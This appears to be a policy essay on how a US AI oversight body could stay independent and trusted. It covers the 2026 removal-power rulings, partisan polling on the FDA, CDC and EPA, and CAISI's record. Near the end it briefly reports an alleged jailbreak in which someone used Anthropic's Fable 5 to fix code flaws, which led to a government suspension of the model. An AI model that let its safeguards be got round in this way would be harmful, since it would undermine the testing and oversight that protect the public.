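Elena Kagan argued for presidential control of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001), an article she wrote as a law professor after working in Bill Clinton's White House. She argued that agencies are more accountable when the president openly directs them, because the public can see who is responsible, and that a president elected by the whole country has more reason than most officials to consider the general public. She also wrote that shielding an agency from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority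 over the insulated activities", so the agency would still be subject to politics. An AI commission shielded in this way would depend heavily on the legislators who set its budget, and AI companies would know to lobby them.

There is also a practical argument. A new AI body needs money, computing power, security clearances and cooperation from companies. A president who regards its work as part of his own programme can get it these things much faster than a board of independent experts could. CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, is well placed to receive this support. But if a president loses interest or dislikes the findings, the body may lose its funding just as quickly.

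### Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices made the argument for presidential control a constitutional rule in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and said that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court unanimously upheld that limit on firing FTC commissioners.

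Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, overruled that case. He reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, who needs subordinates because he cannot carry out all the laws alone. The power they use is still his, and he cannot be responsible for what they do if he cannot dismiss them. Roberts borrowed James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. He argued that protecting officials from removal breaks this chain. Without that protection, he wrote, people who see officials using power badly know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

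Roberts quoted Kagan's article in support, but Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent. Her two positions are compatible because in 2001 she had defended presidential control as good government, without claiming that the Constitution forbids Congress to choose a different arrangement.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried that presidents would now control all the powers Congress had given agencies like the FTC, which make rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take any of that power back. Gorsuch wants the courts to return these powers to Congress and to judges, partly by requiring clear authority in a statute whenever an agency claims an extraordinary power. Stopping a company from releasing its main product could well count as one, so an AI agency that claimed this power under an older, vaguer law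 would risk losing in court.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court sided with the official in a second case that day, *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage applications, which her lawyers describe as an inadvertent error. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the charges.

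The majority did not decide whether the charges would justify firing her. It said the threshold for removal is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. If the threshold were low, any past misstep could become a pretext for firing a governor, and governors would know this when they voted.

Roberts also wrote this opinion, and he used history to explain why Congress may protect the Fed. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and the bank that followed it was similarly independent. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Fed needs to be independent and to appear independent.

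That argument is about perceived legitimacy, and it's hard to see why it should apply only to money. People can suspect political manipulation of a safety test as easily as of an interest rate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter, asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) describes the history in both opinions as inaccurate.

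Cook's position is still uncertain. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* that Trump set up a committee in October to investigate her, a few weeks after the Fed raised interest rates against his wishes. In November she refused to appear before it and called its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

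The rate rise gives some support to Roberts's argument about blame. Trump had chosen the Fed's chair, but he and some of his advisers said that the wider rate-setting committee had forced the rise. With twelve people voting, the public can't easily tell whom to hold responsible.

### What kind of AI commission Congress could still create

Congress could still create an AI commission with members from both parties and long terms, but the president could probably fire them at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the *Slaughter* ruling likely covers any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues in federal court. The chance of protecting an AI commission's members from removal therefore depends on the commission's powers.

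| What the AI body does | Could the law protect its leaders from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Writes binding rules, blocks models, or fines or sues companies | Almost certainly not |
| Tests models or investigates accidents, and reports to Congress | Perhaps |
| Hears companies' appeals as a specialised court | Undecided |

Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and an earlier case had treated gathering information as part of that work. A body that tested models for Congress and had no power over companies might qualify. But Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence, so an AI accident investigator could not count on protection. Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

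The Court did not say whether Congress may continue to protect lower officials and civil servants, including an AI agency's expert staff, from dismissal. If Congress may not, an agency could no longer truthfully describe its staff as experts whom politicians cannot punish, which was the description that worked best in Feinstein's experiments.

Congress has other ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority large enough to need at least one minority-party vote. A president could still fire that party's members, as Trump did at the FTC, which had only two commissioners left by June 2026. But a commission with such rules could not then act.

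Whether that would restrain a president depends on what happens to AI models while the commission's seats are empty. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, a president who wants it to stop blocking models can empty the seats. If every model needs approval first, empty seats stop all releases, and the president has a strong reason to fill them. These rules would also slow the commission down.

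Congress could still write removal protection into the law, but that would be risky. When the Court strikes down such a protection, it has usually left the rest of the law in force. A commission that Congress made powerful because it expected the commission to be independent would then keep its powers but answer to the president. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary that welcomes the ruling, stresses that any president has the power to remove officials. Legislators deciding how much power to give an AI commission should therefore consider how a president they distrust might use it.

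### Authority that changes hands with each election

Voters will find it hard to correct an AI regulator through elections. People choose a US president for many reasons at once, and few would change their vote over one blocked model. A president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can no longer threaten to remove them. Ministers in a parliamentary system such as Britain's are easier to hold to account between elections, because they must answer questions in Parliament and can lose their jobs at any time.

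If the president can fire an agency's head, the losing party's voters also have good reason to distrust the agency and suspect that it will favour the president's friends. Sotomayor warned that presidents could use agencies against their enemies and to do favours for allies. An AI agency would offer unusual opportunities for this, since only a few companies build the most advanced models and delaying one helps its rivals.

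Someone who agrees with Roberts could reply that people usually distrust a government they voted against, and that they can win back power. That is a fair answer to disputes about values, such as how much risk to accept, but it is less convincing for disputes about test results. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not depend on who is president, and the tests become much less useful if half the country believes it does.

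Companies have a different complaint. Sotomayor argued that firms had organised their affairs expecting some decisions to depend on law and expertise, not only on political favour. An AI company might plan a data centre under one president and train a model in it under the next, whose appointees could apply very different rules. In 2026, Anthropic lost and regained permission to offer its newest models within a month, under one president and through a department he already controlled.

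Removal protection gave companies less stability than this argument implies. Sotomayor herself wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that the FTC's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. Presidents chose its chair, and they can often influence protected agencies through the budget. She was arguing that such agencies already answered to elected leaders, which is a strong reply to Roberts. But it also means that companies could never rely on the FTC's policies to outlast an election. Protecting an AI commission in the same way would probably slow political shifts in its policies without preventing them.

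### Which part of the dispute surveys can settle

No survey can show who ought to control an AI agency. Even if 90% of Americans trusted an independent commission, Roberts could still say that it was using power the Constitution gives to the president. A commission under the president's control might be the only kind with a right to decide, whether or not most people trusted it.

Survey evidence so far suggests that presidential control does not make people more willing to accept an agency's decisions. Presidential involvement did not significantly raise legitimacy in any of Feinstein's scenarios. In a survey by DiGiuseppe and his colleagues, the prospect of presidential power over interest rates made people more protective of the Fed.

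Neither study tested the most important part of the argument, that voters can remove the person responsible. A better experiment would describe the same unpopular decision to everyone, but tell some participants that the president could fire the agency's head and others that he could not. Some in each group would also read that the next election could reverse the policy. If Roberts's reasoning describes how voters think, people who dislike the decision should accept it more readily when they know they can vote against whoever was responsible.

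The two rulings also allow a real-world comparison, because on the same day the Court ended removal protection at the FTC and confirmed it at the Fed. If presidential control raises acceptance, public opinion of the FTC should improve relative to the Fed, including among voters whose party is out of power. If control mainly gives the president's opponents a reason to distrust the agency, the FTC's partisan gap should widen, then reverse when the other party wins the White House. The comparison would be rough, because Trump had fired the FTC's Democrats more than a year before the ruling and pollsters would first need to find enough people with an opinion of the FTC.

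## Did the FDA, CDC and EPA lose trust over decisions or over control?

The five views differ first on why people stop trusting an agency. Some attribute the loss of trust to the agency's decisions, while the view built on partisanship attributes it to who is in charge. Polls on the FDA, the CDC and the EPA allow a rough comparison, because all three have made bitterly disputed decisions since 2020 and control of each has passed between the parties twice. The comparison is rough because the decisions and the changes of control mostly came together. For example, when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, he made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, his health secretary. Democrats then had new leaders to dislike and, within months, new policies too.

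### How the FDA became powerful

Of the three, the FDA most resembles an AI regulator with the power to block products, since a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that much of its influence came from its reputation. Doctors, drug companies, members of Congress and patients' groups each saw the FDA differently. They might judge it on its results, ethics, technical skill or respect for procedure, and a decision that impressed one group could alarm another.

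The FDA owes much of that reputation to its refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, which was already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, kept rejecting the application because she found the safety data inadequate. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. When American newspapers reported the story in 1962, Kelsey became a national hero, and Congress soon required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

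Kelsey had angered a company, but neither party took its side. Americans could also see the harm she had prevented, because other countries had allowed the drug to be sold. An AI agency may never have such clear proof that it was right to block a model, because a model that isn't released anywhere causes no harm, whether or not it is dangerous.

In 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency loosened its rules. In the mid-1990s Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader in the House, blamed the FDA for destroying jobs, but the agency kept its power to refuse drugs. This history fits the idea of stored goodwill fairly well, though Carpenter's evidence is mostly about professionals and politicians, who knew the agency far better than most voters do.

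### Republican trust in the CDC from 2020 to 2023

At the start of the pandemic, both parties trusted the CDC. In April 2020, around nine in ten Republicans told KFF, a non-profit health research organisation, that they trusted it for reliable information about the coronavirus. By September the share was closer to six in ten, as Undark (2020) reported. KFF (2020) also found that Republican trust in Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, fell steeply.

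Trump, a Republican, was president throughout those five months and had chosen the CDC's director. People whose trust depended only on whether their own party ran the agency would not have changed their minds. But Trump had begun to criticise the CDC, complaining in July that its guidelines for reopening schools were too tough and expensive. Republicans may have disliked the guidelines, or they may have followed Trump's lead.

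By September 2023, under Joe Biden, only 40% of Republicans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. The 2020 question was different, but if the two are roughly comparable, about 30 points of the 50-point drop in Republicans' trust came before Biden took office.

In 2020, 85% of Democrats worried about political pressure on vaccine approval, compared with 61% of independents and 35% of Republicans, according to a survey summary by Langer Research (2020). Yet in October 2020, when most of the public thought Trump was intervening in the agencies' work, KFF found that 71% had at least a fair amount of trust in the FDA to make sure an approved vaccine was safe. Many people apparently believed an agency was under political pressure and still expected it to do its job.

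### A steady total and two opposite changes

In September 2023, under Biden, and in April 2025, under Trump, KFF asked how much people trusted the FDA to provide reliable information about vaccines. The table shows the shares who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The 2023 total comes from WYDaily (2025), a local news site in Virginia.

| Trust in the FDA on vaccines | September 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
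|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86% | 67% | −19 |
| Republicans | 42% | 52% | +10 |
| All adults | 61% | 57% | −4 |
| Partisan gap | 44 points | 15 points | −29 |

The total hardly moved because the two parties moved in opposite directions. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of the public, the Democrats' loss would lower the total by about 6 points and the Republicans' gain would raise it by about 3. That net fall of 3 points is close to the 4 that KFF found. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that a new president and health secretary had made almost no difference.

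The partisan gap in trust shrank by two-thirds, mainly because the party that had trusted the institution more lost trust in it, as also happened with the Supreme Court in 2026. A trust target for an AI agency should therefore set a minimum level for each party, since the gap can also be small when both parties distrust the agency.

Gallup's job-performance ratings for the CDC show the same convergence. In September 2025, 34% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans rated its work excellent or good, according to Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025). Over the previous year, the Democratic figure had fallen 31 points and the Republican figure had risen 10, narrowing the gap from 46 points to 5.

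The control view predicts such opposite movements, and Gallup has seen them after other changes of president. But if control were all that mattered, one party should gain about as much trust as the other loses. KFF (2026) and an earlier KFF poll show that between September 2023 and January 2026, trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell by 33 points among Democrats, from 88% to 55%. Among Republicans, whose trust started low enough to rise much further, it rose by only 3 points, from 40% to 43%.

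### Two polls that disagree about which party trusts the CDC

The largest fall appears in *One Year In* (2026), a spring poll that the de Beaumont Foundation ran with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's health recommendations dropped from 92% to 34% in a year, while the share of Republicans who did rose slightly, from 63% to 67%.

KFF found something quite different a few months later.

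| Trust in 2026 (%) | Harvard and de Beaumont, spring | KFF, summer |
|---|---|---|
| CDC: Democrats | 34 | 58 |
| CDC: Republicans | 67 | 49 |
| CDC: all adults | 50 | 51 |
| FDA: Democrats | 37 | 52 |
| FDA: Republicans | 71 | 56 |
| FDA: all adults | 53 | 51 |

Overall trust in the CDC is almost the same in both polls, but Republicans trust it more than Democrats by 33 points in one, while Democrats trust it more by 9 points in the other. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months without moving the overall figure, so the difference probably comes from the polls themselves.

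The order of the questions may explain much of the partisan split in the answers. The Harvard and de Beaumont survey first asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office. It then asked whether the new leadership under Trump had made them trust the federal health agencies more or less, and then how much they trusted each agency now. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center, says this order makes polarised partisan answers more likely. Someone who has just said that the new leadership made them trust the agencies less, or more, will probably answer the next question to match.

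Respondents' memories also suggest that trust depends partly on which party runs an agency. In 2026, only 52% of Republicans recalled having trusted the CDC before Trump's return, but in March 2025, 63% had said they trusted it. Some may have gained trust in the first weeks of the new administration. Others had probably forgotten how much they trusted the CDC when Democrats ran it.

The pollsters also ask about different things:

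| Pollster | What people are rating |
|---|---|
| KFF | How far they trust the agency for reliable information, on vaccines in most polls and on health in general in summer 2026 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | How far they trust the agency's recommendations to improve health |
| Gallup | Whether the agency is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job |
| Pew | Whether they have a favourable or unfavourable view of it |

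A Democrat might still trust the CDC's figures on flu but not its advice, which would raise KFF's number and lower Harvard's. KFF's wording has varied too, as KFF (2026) notes on a chart of trust in the CDC under three administrations. The Harvard survey also counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, while KFF seems to count many of them as independents. That should make Harvard's party groups more moderate than KFF's, so it can't explain why Harvard's groups are further apart.

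In all the polls, Democrats trust the CDC much less than they did under Biden. The 58-point fall is probably overstated, but even the 33-point fall KFF found would be disastrous for any regulator.

### What the timing shows

*A View from 100 Days* (2025), an earlier survey by Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC. The interviews took place from March 10 to 31, 2025, about two months after Trump took office. If a change of control were enough to destroy trust, Democrats should have lost theirs by then. On this evidence, the new leadership did little damage to their trust until it began to make decisions.

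KFF's poll from April 2025 weakens that conclusion. In it, 70% of Democrats trusted the CDC on vaccines, down 18 points from September 2023. The health department had begun dismissing thousands of employees on April 1, between the two surveys, but the subject of the question probably mattered more, because Kennedy was best known for his opinions on vaccines. The two KFF polls were nineteen months apart, so some of the loss may have come before Trump's return.

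Trust among Democrats kept falling after April, to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. In that time Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, Trump fired the agency's new director, and the administration cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Nearly half of the Democrats' 33-point drop in trust therefore came while the administration was making these decisions and the party in charge stayed the same.

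Many Democrats had expected this. In the spring 2025 survey by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 76% of Democrats said the new leaders would make them trust federal health recommendations less, while 57% of Republicans expected to trust them more. Some of this was surely partisan prejudice, but Kennedy had criticised vaccines for years, so someone who distrusted the CDC as soon as he took over may have been sensibly predicting its decisions.

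Republicans' trust in the CDC on vaccines rose to 51% by April 2025 and fell back to 43% the following January. The January poll has a margin of error of 6 points for each party, so part of that fall could be chance. Still, there is no sign that policies aimed partly at Republican complaints had won Republicans over. Kennedy predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard of the change, 53% said it made them trust the federal health agencies less and 14% said more. About half of the Republicans in that group said it made no difference.

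Comparing Trump's two terms also holds control constant. In Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen*, Democrats rated every agency that appeared in both surveys lower in 2025 than in 2019, and Republicans rated only the Department of Homeland Security higher. Something other than control therefore lowered these ratings, most likely the pandemic, the agencies' conduct since then, or a general loss of trust in government.

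### Judging the advice and the adviser

In January 2026 the administration published new dietary guidelines. In the Harvard and de Beaumont survey, 89% of Democrats supported the advice to avoid or sharply limit sugar and highly processed food, 79% supported eating more protein, and 44% supported consuming more beef and whole milk. But only 37% supported the changes to the guidelines overall, less than for any of the parts the survey asked about. Among Republicans, 83% supported the changes overall. Some Democrats may have objected to other parts, but many probably liked the advice and disliked where it came from.

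Attitudes to vaccination show that people can also lose trust in an adviser without changing their minds about the advice. About 77% of adults think parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school, and that share has stayed between 74% and 79% since 2021. When Democrats turned against the CDC, they continued to support vaccines and relied on other sources, such as doctors and medical associations.

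Trust in state health departments fell too, from 80% to 66% in the same year, although Trump does not run them. Distrust of federal officials may have spread to public health officials in general, much as Easton worried that distrust of one president might spread to all presidents. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the drop.

Some poll answers may express party loyalty more than belief. According to a KFF column, 74% of Republicans trusted Trump for reliable information about vaccines, while 73% of Republican parents trusted their child's doctor. The column concludes that for many people "every question can be a party loyalty test". If so, part of the change in these polls comes from people showing support for their party, and they may still follow the agency's advice when a child is ill.

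### Decisions that the governing party disliked

An agency that defies the party in power gives a better test, because its decision then goes against the party that controls it. In October 2020, the FDA told vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose before applying for emergency authorisation, which ruled out a vaccine before the election. The White House had tried to block this requirement, and Trump called it a political hit job. In the KFF survey from the same month, 71% trusted the FDA to ensure a safe vaccine, so the dispute hadn't ruined the agency's standing. That total doesn't show whether the dispute raised trust among Democrats or lowered it among Republicans.

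In September 2025, under the second Trump administration, the FDA approved another generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he had lost confidence in the agency's leadership. Even so, 56% of Republicans trusted the FDA for health information in summer 2026, compared with 52% who trusted it on vaccines in April 2025. The questions differ, and many voters may never have heard of the approval, but there is no sign of a large drop in Republican trust.

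The president openly criticised the CDC in 2020 but did not lead an attack on the FDA over mifepristone. This contrast suggests, though only weakly, that voters notice a decision against their party mainly when the party's leader complains. There are only two cases, and one occurred during a pandemic. To test this better, pollsters would need to ask about an agency shortly before and after such a decision, report the answers by party, and find out who had heard of the decision.

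### What independents think

Independents lost a lot of trust in the CDC, although a theory based on party loyalty predicts that they should change their minds less than partisans do, because they have no party to win or lose the White House. According to TechTarget, KFF found that the share of independents who trusted the CDC for vaccine information fell from 61% in September 2023 to 46% in January 2026. In the Harvard and de Beaumont survey, which doesn't count people who lean towards a party as independents, trust fell from 77% to 47% in a year. In the same survey, 48% of independents said the new leadership had made them trust the agencies less, and 15% said more.

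This is the best evidence that the agencies lost some trust because of their conduct, but it has two weaknesses. First, independents who dislike Trump or Kennedy personally may judge the CDC by who controls it. Second, lopsided changes also happen outside health agencies. The Supreme Court lost approval among Republicans in 2026 without gaining much among Democrats. People may react more strongly to losing an institution than to winning one.

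The complaints people chose are more informative. In the Harvard and de Beaumont survey, 70% of independents and 54% of Republicans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the agencies' recommendations too much. Sixty percent of independents also agreed that the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes, while Republicans were almost evenly divided. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to overstate agreement, but it is striking that so many Republicans accepted these criticisms when 80% of Republicans approved of what the agencies were doing.

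Republicans' approval of the agencies does not seem to depend on thinking them impartial. In April 2026, KFF asked about confidence in the agencies to act "independently without interference from outside interests". Only 40% of adults had at least some confidence in the CDC to do so, and 36% in each of the FDA and the EPA. For the CDC, the figure was 47% among Democrats, 38% among independents and 37% among Republicans. The question did not specify who was interfering, so a Democrat may have been thinking of Kennedy and a Republican of drug companies. People may accept a lack of independence when they like the person in charge, as with the Republicans who trusted a Fed they expected Trump to influence.

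Party control explains which party's voters gained trust in the agencies and which lost it. It does not explain why independents lost trust, or why Democrats kept losing it for a year after control changed. A new AI agency should expect some of the governing party's opponents to distrust it from the start, but its own conduct could make that distrust much worse.

### The EPA's crisis and recovery in 1983

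The EPA lost its standing and regained it under the same president, Ronald Reagan. Richard Nixon, also a Republican, had created the agency in December 1970, when both parties wanted stronger environmental laws. The Senate had passed its version of that year's Clean Air Act with no votes against. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, took polluting cities to court and banned most uses of the pesticide DDT.

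In 1981 Ronald Reagan appointed Anne Gorsuch to run the EPA. She cut the agency's budget by more than a fifth, and it brought far fewer cases against polluters. Congress began to investigate whether officials had favoured companies and timed toxic waste cleanup money to help Republican candidates. Gorsuch withheld documents on Reagan's orders, and in December 1982 the House held her in contempt, with some Republicans voting in favour. She resigned the following March.

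Reagan asked Ruckelshaus to come back, and the Senate confirmed him by 97 votes to 0. Ruckelshaus had insisted on choosing his own senior staff, and he replaced most of Gorsuch's team. He also promised to run the agency "in a fishbowl". Senior officials had to publish their appointment calendars and enter outside comments on proposed rules in the public record. Within months, employee morale and the agency's relations with Congress had improved greatly.

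The White House had not changed hands, so party control can't explain the EPA's recovery. Its new head, open procedures and return to enforcing the law can explain it. The case also gives some support to the view that agencies should answer to elected leaders, because no law protected Gorsuch from dismissal, so Reagan could replace her team quickly once it had become a political burden.

But Ruckelshaus had advantages that few appointees could match. Both parties already knew and respected him, and many Republicans in Congress wanted the EPA to succeed. Even so, the White House rejected his plan to reduce acid rain. The evidence of recovery comes mainly from Congress, the press and the agency's staff. It does not include regular polling by party, which exists for the CDC today, so ordinary voters may have noticed much less of the recovery.

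### The EPA and the endangerment finding

Climate change made agreement between the parties much harder. In 2009, under Barack Obama, the EPA formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and trucks. Trump's EPA repealed it in February 2026, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act did not allow such regulation.

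Democrats had turned against the EPA before the repeal was final. The share of adults who rated its work excellent or good fell from 32% in 2024 (Gallup, 2024) to 25% in September 2025, two months after the EPA proposed the repeal. Government Executive's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* reports that the rating fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 10 among Republicans. As at the CDC, new leaders and a disputed policy arrived together, and Gallup polled too seldom to separate their effects.

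People are much less divided about the EPA's basic work. In an April 2026 survey of 2,025 voters by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, 93% said the agency should monitor air and water pollution and 84% said it should take polluters to court (*EPN EPA Survey Toplines*, 2026).

Voters were less keen on the goals of particular administrations. Only 56% wanted the EPA to make the country a world leader on climate change. Among the aims Trump's appointee had announced, restoring American "energy dominance" had 36% support and making the United States the world's AI capital had 16%.

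The group has an interest in showing that people value the EPA, and hardly anyone will say they oppose monitoring pollution. But its question comes closer to measuring diffuse support than the trust polls do, because it is about what the agency should do, whoever runs it. Only 3% said the EPA should not monitor pollution, so most people in each party must want it to. At the same time, 34% thought the agency was on the wrong track, 31% thought it was heading in the right direction, and 35% weren't sure.

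## What has happened to the first AI oversight bodies

The oldest AI oversight bodies date from 2023, so any goodwill they have must come from what people have seen them do since then. The FDA, by contrast, had refused drugs for decades before the pandemic divided the parties over it, and William Ruckelshaus could rebuild the EPA on a record that both parties remembered. Americans have seen AI oversight bodies do very little, because the most disputed decisions about AI models came from other parts of the government.

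### The American centre under two presidents

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and it tested models that companies chose to share. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Donald Trump returned to office and later took a job at Anthropic.

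In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing models, although it had seemed likely to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Companies often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do (NIST, 2026).

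The centre's work had changed much less than its name, but few voters were in a position to know that. A Democrat or a Republican who heard only Lutnick's statement could easily have concluded that the government had stopped testing AI for safety, and the Republican might have been pleased.

In April 2026 the centre appointed Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and lost him within days. Mitchell's sources said the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the administration had declared it a national security risk.

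Burns would have been judging the models of a company he had recently worked for, which was a reasonable objection to him. But according to Goldman, unnamed officials gave reporters a different explanation, that nobody had told the officials about his appointment. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

### The order to stop publishing

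For a few weeks that spring, the White House seemed to be considering a much stronger system. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said a new process might release future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". But the executive order that Trump signed on June 2 has a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

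The order also assigned important work to agencies other than CAISI. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when AI developers and researchers could see the results.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. It adds that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

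Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But a short public verdict would carry less risk, and without one outsiders can't tell whether the testers found anything.

After the June order, the US centre for AI safety published guidance on handling incidents and several reports on Chinese models, according to NIST's list of the centre's news. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, therefore went too far in stating that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On July 17, for example, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later the centre and its British counterpart published a joint report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated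 attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The list includes no report since June devoted to an American model. The centre has therefore published its criticism of foreign companies, which neither party is likely to defend, and withheld its judgments of the companies whose products American voters use and whose conduct politicians argue about. In Gibson and Caldeira's theory, goodwill grows as people see an institution disappoint each side in turn. People can't see the centre do that if it publishes only findings that hardly any American voter objects to.

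### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic received the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the Journal's report. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours.

The government has not published the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), so the fullest account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company subject to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and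 fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the officials may have known something they could not reveal. But voters who wanted to judge the dispute fairly had evidence from only one side.

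On June 26 the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought both models back on July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed under pressure from the administration and said it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

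The legality of the action against Anthropic is also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export control rules "a strained fit". The government could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled goods, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in May 2025.

Some critics thought the security concern was a pretext. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* voiced the suspicion that the administration was using regulation to hurt a company it had been feuding with for almost a year. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against that theory, because they show that officials were worried about other companies' models too. So does how quickly the government backed down. Still, the government negotiated a limit with OpenAI before its launch, but ordered Anthropic,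 without notice, to withdraw a product it was already selling. An agency with published standards could have explained why it treated the two companies differently.

### Who made the decisions

Officially, the Commerce Department made the decision on Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CAISI is part of the same department, so a casual reader might assume that its testers had failed the model.

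Transformer's July article describes something very different, a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and some business leaders. Lutnick seems to have mattered less. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and someone reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do, but the tests appear to have made little difference. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. CAISI was also only marginally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

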